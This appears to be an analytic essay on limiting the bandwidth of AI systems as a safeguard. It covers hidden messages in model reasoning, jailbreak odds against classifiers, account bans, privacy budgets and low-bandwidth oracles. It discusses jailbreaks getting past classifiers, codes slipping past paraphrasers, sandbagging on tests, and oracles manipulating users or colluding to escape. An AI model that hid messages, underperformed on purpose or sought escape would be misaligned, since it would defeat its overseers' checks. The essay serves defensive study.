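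Usefulness can be a better measure of a hidden message than its length in bits, because the harm depends on what the receiver can do with the message. One hidden bit that answers a yes-or-no question can raise the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent, a gap of 50 points. Three hundred hidden bits that are irrelevant to the task produce no gap. A limit of 3 bits per kilobyte would permit the one-bit answer after a few hundred characters, but would permit the 300 irrelevant bits only after 100 kilobytes. Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion requires someone to decide how sensitive a short message is, and that person can use the gap to measure this.

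Unlike older ways of detecting hidden messages, the measure also doesn't require comparing a suspicious text with ordinary text. To make that comparison for a model's reasoning, an auditor would need a sample known to contain no code, but determining whether text contains a code is the original problem. The comparison also fails when a scheme produces text that is statistically identical to ordinary text. Such a scheme can still leave a gap, because the receiver acts on the message. In the experiments with six planted codes, every code left a gap of 27 to 52 points, including those that both paraphrasers had missed.

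Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a different kind of paraphraser. A paraphraser can close the gap by making the text less useful to the receiver or more useful to the sentinel. They rewarded a small model for closing the gap but penalised it if the receiver's answer changed, so it had to make the text more useful to the sentinel. The model learned to rewrite the coin reasoning so that the sentinel could use it, and the gap almost disappeared. This paraphraser reveals the hidden content instead of destroying it, which is more helpful to someone who wants to know what a model is doing. So far it has worked only on a toy task with a known code.

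Measuring the gap requires an auditor who can record the text, give it to both readers and observe what they do in a setting where their actions cause no harm. Both readers also have to perform at their best. For one of the planted codes, the sentinel was right only 48 per cent of the time, mainly because it was not used to the style of the text. When it first restated the text in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65 per cent and the apparent gap shrank. Missing a real gap is more dangerous, and this could happen if a receiver that knows about the test deliberately does badly.

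The result also depends on the task the auditor chooses. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was close to zero when the task was to solve the original problem, because the numbers were enough. It was large when the task was to detect whether the model had remarked on being tested. They suggest using a set of tasks based on the specific harms an auditor is worried about. A message that the receiver acts on only after the test would still produce no gap on any of these tasks.

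## Limits on the number of attempts and the length of inputs

Upload limits and paraphrasing restrict a system's outputs, but a defender can also restrict its inputs by limiting how many attempts an attacker gets or how long each input may be. Log-in systems have limited attempts for decades, and security engineers accept this as real protection.

### Guessing a code

A random six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker who gets ten guesses in total has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. More time or computing power doesn't improve those odds, because the account locks after the tenth failure. If the system instead allows ten guesses a day with no limit on the total, an attacker will find a four-digit code within 1,000 days, and in about 500 on average.

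NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most 100 failed attempts in a row with one password, code generator or other login method. The system must then disable that method until the user links it to the account again. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a six-digit one-time code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. NIST chose this limit to balance that risk against the trouble of recovering locked accounts. The limit is ten for a PIN that unlocks a key on the user's own device. People do not choose PINs at random, so NIST also recommends refusing common ones such as 123456.

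The limit of 100 covers only consecutive failures. NIST recommends resetting the count when the real user logs in, which makes it harder for an attacker to lock that user out. But an attacker who stops at 99 guesses between log-ins never reaches the limit, so it restricts the rate of guessing but not the total. If the user logs in once a day, the attacker gets about 36,000 guesses a year, and a 3.5 per cent chance of matching a six-digit code that changes each time.

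A limit on each account also does little to protect a service with many accounts. Suppose an attacker makes ten guesses on each of a million accounts with random six-digit codes. Each guess has a one-in-a-million chance, so the attacker will get into about ten accounts. The limit still protects any particular user, but it doesn't protect the service from an attacker who will accept any account. To reduce the expected number of break-ins to 0.001, the codes would need ten digits.

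The service could instead count failures across all accounts, but honest users also make mistakes. If each of them mistypes a code once a month, the service records about 33,000 failures a day, and 1,000 more from an attacker will be hard to notice. At that rate, the attacker opens about one account every three years, which many services could tolerate.

### Repeated attempts on an AI safeguard

Developers train AI models to refuse dangerous requests. Some also run classifiers, separate models that read the prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these protections. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

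1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A safeguard that is ten times better gives the same protection against ten times as many attempts. Researchers have found that repeated attempts and longer inputs both make attacks on AI safeguards more likely to succeed.

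The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but often they are not. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test in which classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. If each attempt had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 230 attempts. But the same few prompts may get through every time, in which case repeating a blocked prompt would achieve nothing, and an attacker who knew a working prompt would need only one attempt.

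Attackers learn from their attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Anthropic's defences stopped the vast majority, and the laboratory reused the methods that worked in a larger campaign. Unlike a guessed code, which opens one account, a successful jailbreak may work for everyone who hears about it until the developer fixes the weakness.

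Repairs can be quick, though putting a new classifier into service can take days. Anthropic built and tested one in a few hours, training it on variations of the earlier half of about 16,000 prompts from its testers. The success rate of the later half fell from 11 to 0.53 per cent. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 220 tries to have the same chance of success that ten tries gave before. The new classifier also blocked 21.5 per cent of one set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9.

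### Shorter inputs

A cap on input length inconveniences honest users, who want models to read contracts and large programs. The cap also has to cover everything the model reads at once, including earlier messages and attached files, because otherwise a user can send a long input in parts.

Even a strict cap on input length leaves far too many possible inputs to test. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible inputs of ten tokens. The cap can make jailbreaks harder to find, but a developer cannot use it to prove that none exist.

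To prove by testing that a system has no jailbreaks, a developer would have to restrict users to a fixed list of inputs. A form with five menus of ten options each, for example, allows 100,000 combinations. The developer could run all of them in advance, check the answers and store the approved ones. This would eliminate jailbreaks through the form, but it would also remove most of the reasons for using a chatbot.

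### Long chains of dangerous help

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed its strongest safeguards at universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field. Its classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic did not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks or prevent the model from giving single, commonly available facts.

Anthropic based this choice on advice from biosecurity experts. They said that making such weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill and often fails, so a model would contribute mainly by helping repeatedly over a long time. Anthropic expected someone with basic scientific training to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Its safeguards therefore limit the volume of dangerous help, and some isolated answers may still get through. As with upload limits, the length of the task gives defenders time to react.

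A long chain of questions also improves the defender's odds if each answer needs its own jailbreak. An attacker with an even chance on each question has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 answers in a row. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage because the attacker can reuse it for every question.

In a public challenge, Anthropic asked testers to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. They needed 50 hours on average, and the last answer took at least three hours even after they had the other seven. An automatic grader rated the quality of their answers, which a novice working alone would struggle to judge. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it later deployed might be easier to defeat, because they were smaller and tuned to block fewer honest requests.

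Anthropic also relied on finding and repairing universal jailbreaks quickly. It predicted that effective, publicly known ones would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026, Anthropic knew of none that had become public since the launch, but those it had learned of privately took longer to repair than it had hoped. Even one day in ten is 36 days a year, and a patient attacker could save questions for those days. Short windows hinder an attacker most when each question depends on the result of the previous laboratory step.

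### When one answer is enough

One objection is that some single answers or long conversations could do serious damage. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough to cause harm. Someone might also get a complete plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic thought this less likely but said it could not be confident.

In one of its own trials, Anthropic gave participants two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic reports that those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for those who had only the internet. All of them still made critical errors, which supports the view that a novice would need continuing help, but the scores show that two days of access are already useful.

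Newer models can also do more in one sitting. In 2026, someone used Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers did not block it because the project's stated focus was on weakening the virus, and Anthropic does not allege that the researcher meant harm. Writing a grant application falls far short of building a weapon, but the speed is a reason to doubt that useful help will always take weeks.

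In computer security the objection is stronger, because a paragraph may be enough to describe an unknown flaw in widely used software. A draft scale that Anthropic published in 2026 for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks takes this into account. A jailbreak that works on only one flaw scores zero for breadth, one of the scale's four measures, but assessors may raise the overall rating if a single output is dangerous enough, even if the method is narrow or unreliable. This exception resembles Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion, but it applies after someone has found the jailbreak.

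Anthropic says its biology classifiers for Claude Fable 5 now block material with both peaceful and harmful uses, as well as clearly harmful material. This catches a larger number of individual dangerous answers, but also blocks more legitimate research.

### Bans, identity checks and monitoring

A developer can ban users who keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and leads to a ban with probability *d*. Success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the attacker loses about

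d/p accounts

along the way. If *p* is 0.1 per cent and *d* is 5 per cent, that is 50 accounts. At one dollar per account, the bans cost the attacker 50 dollars. If identity checks raised the price of a usable account to 1,000 dollars, they would cost 50,000. Bans are therefore only as strong as the obstacles to opening a new account.

Those obstacles have been easy to overcome. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to use as training data. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describes resellers in Beijing who advertise openly and forward their customers' requests through accounts registered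 abroad.

The September 2026 report gives figures for later campaigns, from which one can work out how hard each account was working:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

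A daily limit might have caught Alibaba's accounts, but a limit low enough to stop the other two companies would also stop many ordinary users. Alibaba also had a second pool of accounts ready, and its traffic quickly moved there when Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000. In total, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July.

These companies wanted training data, but people seeking restricted biological help used similar methods. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts. The operator returned within days and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

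Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail. This makes new accounts harder to get, but it does not stop someone from using an honest customer's account. One group of criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks. Many people may also use a single account, as with the reseller's account behind the smallpox-related application, which served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

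Monitoring can connect accounts that look harmless separately. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and near-identical prompts that arrive tens of thousands of times. It also tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all of them together. These methods work best against bulk collection. A few dozen dangerous questions spread over several accounts are much harder to detect, and Anthropic may not see them at all if they come through a service that keeps no records.

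All these measures also depend on the company applying them everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access. They averaged around 2,700 exchanges each, more than enough for the long chains that the classifiers were supposed to prevent.

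For advanced biology, Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer the capability only to vetted users, because a classifier cannot determine what a researcher intends. This approach restricts who has access instead of limiting everyone's attempts. It still depends on reliable vetting and on approved users keeping their accounts secure.

### Privacy budgets

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, handles repeated questions more rigorously. Suppose a hospital answers only questions about how many patients have some condition. Someone could ask how many patients have diabetes, then how many patients other than one named person have it. The difference reveals whether that person has diabetes, although each answer looks harmless on its own.

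To prevent this, the hospital adds random noise to each answer. Take two versions of its database that differ in only one person's record. An answering method has privacy loss ε if, for every possible set of answers,

probability with one version ≤ e^ε × probability with the other.

A small ε means that the answers would be almost as likely without that person's record, so they reveal little about it. If the hospital answers *k* questions with fresh noise each time, the factors multiply:

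e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε).

The total loss is therefore at most *k*ε, even if the questioner chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The hospital can set a maximum total in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop answering once the total reaches it. With a budget of 1, it can answer ten questions at 0.1 each. Someone who thought it 50 per cent likely that a patient had diabetes could then become at most 73 per cent sure. After 100 such questions, the total would be 10 and the limit would rise to 99.995 per cent, which gives the patient hardly any protection.

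Averaging can help an attacker with timing leaks but not here, because the budget covers all the answers together. With the standard kind of noise, a count has a typical error of about 1.4/ε. One answer that uses the whole budget of 1 is off by about 1.4 patients. If the attacker asks the same question 100 times at 0.01 each, every answer is off by about 141, and their average is off by about 14.

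The budget applies to the data as a whole, so opening more accounts does not increase it. If the hospital gave 1,000 users a budget of 1 each and they pooled their answers, the total loss could reach 1,000. The hospital therefore has to keep one count for all users, and honest researchers may use up the budget. If it renews the budget every month for the same records, the cap on total loss becomes a cap on loss per month.

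A developer cannot yet keep a running total of the dangerous help its model gives, because nobody has a measure like differential privacy's ε for how much each answer adds to an attacker's abilities. The amount depends on what the attacker already knows and can learn elsewhere. For example, the platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic had no way to count that model's answers.

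## Systems allowed to answer in only a few bits

Some researchers have proposed making a powerful AI system safe by severely restricting what it may say. They worry that a system much more capable than its users could persuade or trick them into giving it more control. A system that may reply only "yes" or "no" has little room for persuasion. In the literature, an "oracle" is a system that can affect the world only by answering questions.

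### Answers chosen from a list

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) made the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and gives whichever answer earns it the highest reward, with nothing earning more than escape. They also assumed that at least one possible answer would eventually lead the users to release it, so an oracle that could say anything would give that answer.

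Their low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a list that people draw up in advance, leaving out any answer that might lead to its escape. In the most extreme version, the oracle answers a single question with yes or no. A longer list might contain the companies on a stock exchange. To find out which share will do best next week, the users wait a week and reward the oracle according to how the company it named ranks among the *m* on the list:

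reward = (m − rank)/(m − 1).

The oracle gets a reward of 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for naming the worst. The list and the reward together define the question, so a sufficiently intelligent oracle may not need it explained in words.

For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This length cap is weaker than a list because nobody knows how to make that estimate reliably. It also leaves too many answers to check, just as a cap on prompt length leaves too many prompts to test.

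### How a cap can become elimination

An answer of *k* bits can take 2^k values. If people examine every value and find it safe to act on, no answer is harmful, regardless of the system's knowledge or goals. This is a form of elimination, since the system can no longer send a harmful message. It does not meet Goguen and Meseguer's definition, because information still passes from the system to its users.

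The examination has to cover what people will do after each possible answer, including when the answer is false. Suppose a hospital has eight drugs that have all passed safety trials, and it asks a system which to try first. A hostile system could waste time by naming the least effective drug, but it could not make the hospital give anyone a drug that hadn't passed. If one of the eight had not passed, the system could name that drug.

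The number of cases soon becomes unmanageable. The table assumes that a full-time examiner spends 30 seconds on each answer and reviews about 200,000 a year.

| Length of answer | Possible answers | Time for one person to examine them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 2 | 1 minute |
| 5 bits | 32 | 16 minutes |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 8.5 hours |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | about 5 years |
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | over 5,000 years |
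| 100 bits | about 10^30 | over 10^24 years |

Thirty seconds is too short to examine an answer with complicated consequences. If each answer takes one working day, one person would need about four years to examine even 1,024 of them. Hiring a thousand examiners raises the limit by only ten bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of answers to examine.

Checking a random sample of answers does not give the same protection. If one answer in a million is harmful, checking a thousand will almost certainly miss it, but a hostile system can choose that answer every time.

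### A judge who sees only short inputs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied similar reasoning to the messages a person reads. In iterated amplification, a training method he proposed, a human overseer answers hard questions by dividing them among many AI assistants, and developers train the next model on the results. He worried about attacks, his term for inputs that could turn an overseer against the task, such as a misleading argument or a blackmail threat. One corrupted overseer or assistant could pass the attack on to the others.

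Christiano's *Universality and Security Amplification* proposes to keep splitting each question until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. This works only if the simplest attack is more complex than the pieces the overseer needs to see. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10^8 possible inputs (about 27 bits) would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10^30 (about 100 bits). He did not know where in between attacks would appear.

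Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, called this low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each task and can read as much as time allows. Saunders equated Christiano's range with about 5 to 20 arbitrary lowercase letters, or 6 to 24 pixels of a coarse greyscale picture. He also noted that if the set of inputs is finite, someone could record the overseer's response to each one in a table and replace the overseer with it. Low-bandwidth oversight can therefore accomplish only what people could by consulting such a table many times.

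Filling in a table for 10^8 inputs would take one person about 500 years at 30 seconds each. Christiano planned less thorough testing. He estimated that ten people could produce two million test inputs a year, and suspected that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. Such testing is a reasonable way to find common attacks, but it can miss a rare one. He was confident partly because he also expected a careful overseer to resist any message this short.

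The overseer also loses some abilities. Translators rely on knowledge about whole sentences, which they cannot break down into small rules. If nobody may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and if the task is split finely enough, the system may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano was more hopeful about recognising pictures. He had played a game in which two people argued about a picture through simpler and simpler claims, until a judge could settle the dispute by looking at one pixel. He believed the honest player could win quite easily, but he had played only three informal rounds, which is little evidence. Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach once he understood that it relied on low-bandwidth oversight.

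### Answers that add up

A list of safe answers may stop being safe when users ask a second question. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagined users who trust any message of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. The users could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle would have only 32 approved answers, but nobody has examined the 1,024 possible combinations, so each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

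A series of *n* answers of *k* bits each can form 2^(nk) sequences. Like the limit on Lampson's bills, a limit on the length of each answer is only a rate cap unless the users also limit the number of questions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to check and reward each answer before asking the next question, which is impossible when only the complete answer can be checked. They also required that the oracle care only about its reward for the current answer, so that it has no reason to spread a plan over several answers. The argument from enumeration works for a single question whatever the system wants, but for a series of questions the users have to trust that training gave the system the right motives, which is what they were trying to avoid.

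*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) describes how to recover a long answer one bit at a time. A hostile system searches for a mathematical proof, and a filter checks the proof and tells the users only whether the search succeeded. The users can then ask whether there is a proof that begins with 0, ask the same about 1, and repeat this for each later digit. This takes about two questions per bit.

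The system cannot falsely claim success, because the filter checks the proof. But it can pretend to fail, and by choosing when to do so it could steer the search towards a valid proof that also contains a harmful message. Christiano planned to put each question to a new copy of the system and destroy any copy that failed, so that no copy would gain by hiding a proof. Commenters replied that the copies might still sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. He later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

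Low-bandwidth oversight has the same problem with combinations. Saunders gave the example of splitting the question of what to do for a user into what the user values and which action best serves those values. Each part looks harmless, but together they produce an action optimised for a possibly mistaken picture of the user's values.

### Ten yes-or-no questions

Rinberg and colleagues, in their study of compressing model text, measured how much help a few bits can give. They used two Anthropic models, the small Haiku 4.5 and the large Opus 4.5. Haiku attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, such as whether a particular step was correct. Opus answered them, and Haiku revised its solution. Only the ten answers, one bit each, have to be sent, because a copy of Haiku on Opus's side can reproduce the questions. Full answers from Opus averaged between 164 and 1,083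 tokens, or thousands of bits.

The main results cover problems that Opus could solve but Haiku at first could not. With the ten answers, Haiku solved 23 to 72 per cent of these on five easier test sets and 7 to 38 per cent on three harder ones.

However, the exchange also gave Haiku a second chance to think. As a control, Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku answer its own questions, so that it received nothing from Opus:

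| Test set | Problems | Solved when Haiku answers itself | Solved when Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Multiple-choice science | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (harder) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Programming (harder) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
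| Humanity's Last Exam (harder) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the second attempt. Over all 557 problems, these rates amount to about 118 solved with Opus's answers and 107 without them. The 72 per cent figure comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku solved almost as many of them alone.

Even this small difference may overstate what Opus contributed, because Rinberg and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether it could see the correct solutions. In another version, which used a wider set of problems, Opus definitely had to rely on its own solutions. Haiku then recovered 22.0 per cent on average, compared with 21.9 per cent in the control. Some exchanges in that version also ended early, which may have lowered both figures.

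In the transcripts, Opus answered yes to every question in 31 per cent of the recoveries, and Haiku corrected its mistake anyway. In another 37 per cent, most answers were yes but one or two exposed a misunderstanding. For example, Haiku had read "10 times more than the fourth friend" as an instruction to add ten times that friend's number, and it corrected this after a single "no". When the exchange failed, Haiku had often asked about the wrong things. On programming problems, it asked about unusual inputs and coding style when the bug was somewhere else. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

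Haiku did better when Opus also wrote the questions, solving 51.5 per cent of the programming problems and 13.1 per cent of those from Humanity's Last Exam. But Haiku also got information from the questions, which contain far more than ten bits, so this result does not show how much ten bits alone can help.

### Help and harm in the same bits

A few bits are most useful to someone who already has most of the answer. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) measured this with a game in which a model asks ten yes-or-no questions to identify one of 1,024 documents. By the entropy formula, an answer carries one full bit if yes and no are equally common and less otherwise. Ten full bits are just enough to single out one document. Kimi K3 got a yes 49 per cent of the time and won 82 per cent of its games. Claude Opus 5 got a yes only 22 per cent of the time and won 41 per cent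 of its games. Its answers carried 0.76 bits each, which leaves about five possible documents after ten questions. GPT-5.6 Sol won only 72 per cent of its games even though it also got a full bit per question.

The same efficiency could help someone do harm. A person whose dangerous plan has only one mistake could use a few answers to find the faulty step. How many bits they need depends on the number of plausible corrections, and ten bits can distinguish 1,024 of them.

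The experiment with Haiku is weak evidence about how often this would happen. The control shows that most of the help did not come from the ten bits, although the abstract's figures suggest that ten bits can carry a lot of help, and so perhaps a lot of harm. Better questioners may get more from the bits. The answerer was also trying to help. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a strong model's wrong answers can mislead the weaker one, but they did not test a model that lied on purpose.

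Limiting each response to ten bits would greatly slow the theft of model weights. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the most capable model could send only yes-or-no answers to a smaller model, which would write the text that users read. Ten bits were between 0.06 and 0.37 per cent of the size of Opus's full answers. If this method worked for all traffic, stealing a 1 TB model would take about 270 to 1,700 days instead of one. It does not yet do so, because the smaller model still fails on most of the problems it could not solve alone.

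### Leaks around the permitted answer

Limiting the answer to a few bits does not limit the information that users can get from its timing. If a system may reply at any second within ten minutes, the timing can carry about nine bits, far more than the one bit in a yes or no. Christiano's filter therefore accepts a message only during the first ten minutes and always reports the result at exactly ten minutes. Silence counts as a failure to find a proof, so it does not become a third answer.

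As Kocher warned, a fixed reporting time does not hide how much power the computer uses. *Side-channels*, a forum post on isolating AI systems, distinguishes such outward leaks, which designers cannot fully prevent, from what a system can learn about its surroundings. A program that always produces the same output from the same input can learn only what its input contains. To achieve this, a developer would have to give the system no clock, network connection or source of random numbers, and use error-correcting memory.

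A system that can only choose from a list of short answers cannot work out which one would best manipulate people if it has no information about them. For example, a system that has only played Go against itself has no data about human psychology.

Commenters objected that real computers are not perfect mathematical functions. Rounding errors can reveal how a machine divides up its work, and a program might be able to build a clock from memory faults it deliberately causes. The post's author replied that random memory faults are very rare. At the highest rate quoted, 20 per billion hours of use, training GPT-3 would have produced about 0.06 faults, and a random fault contains no facts about people or biology. This reply addresses accidental faults better than deliberate ones.

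The larger difficulty is that useful systems need informative inputs. Anyone who wants help with medicine has to supply data about biology, and developers train language models on enormous amounts of text by and about people. Restricting inputs could therefore work as a safeguard for a narrow system that uses simulated physics to design machine parts, but not for a chatbot.

### When one bit is enough

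A single false answer can be disastrous. If engineers ask whether a dam is sound and act on the reply, a false "yes" could kill many people. By Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion, even a one-bit cap is inadequate in this case.

Supporters of short answers can reply that enumeration would reveal this danger to an examiner who asked what would happen after a false "yes". The engineers would then have to inspect the dam themselves, whatever the system told them. This defence is sound, but it limits users to questions on which they can tolerate being deceived.

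Some answers also cause the outcomes they predict. If an oracle names a share and investors rush to buy it, the price rises because of the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommended questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, because it then chooses the outcome instead of predicting it.

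### What short answers are good for

Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask a restricted oracle. He accepted that users can't ask whatever they like or clarify a question through discussion. In his example, someone wants to know which of a million AI safety projects to fund. They ask the oracle to name one, choose another at random, fund both for a year, and reward the oracle if its choice does better.

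This method gets advice from an oracle that cannot explain itself, but each answer takes a year and requires paying for a second project. Picking one project from a list of a million takes 20 bits, so examining the whole list would take years. A commenter described a further risk with lists of possible actions. If a hostile AI were about to emerge and one action on the list would stop it, the oracle might recommend a different action to earn a reward from the hostile AI.

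The cap also excludes some harmless questions. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot calculate the first five decimal places of the square root of 17. Seventeen yes-or-no questions would be enough to find them if each one halved the remaining range, but ten would not. This contradicts the paper's claim that no series of yes-or-no questions would help.
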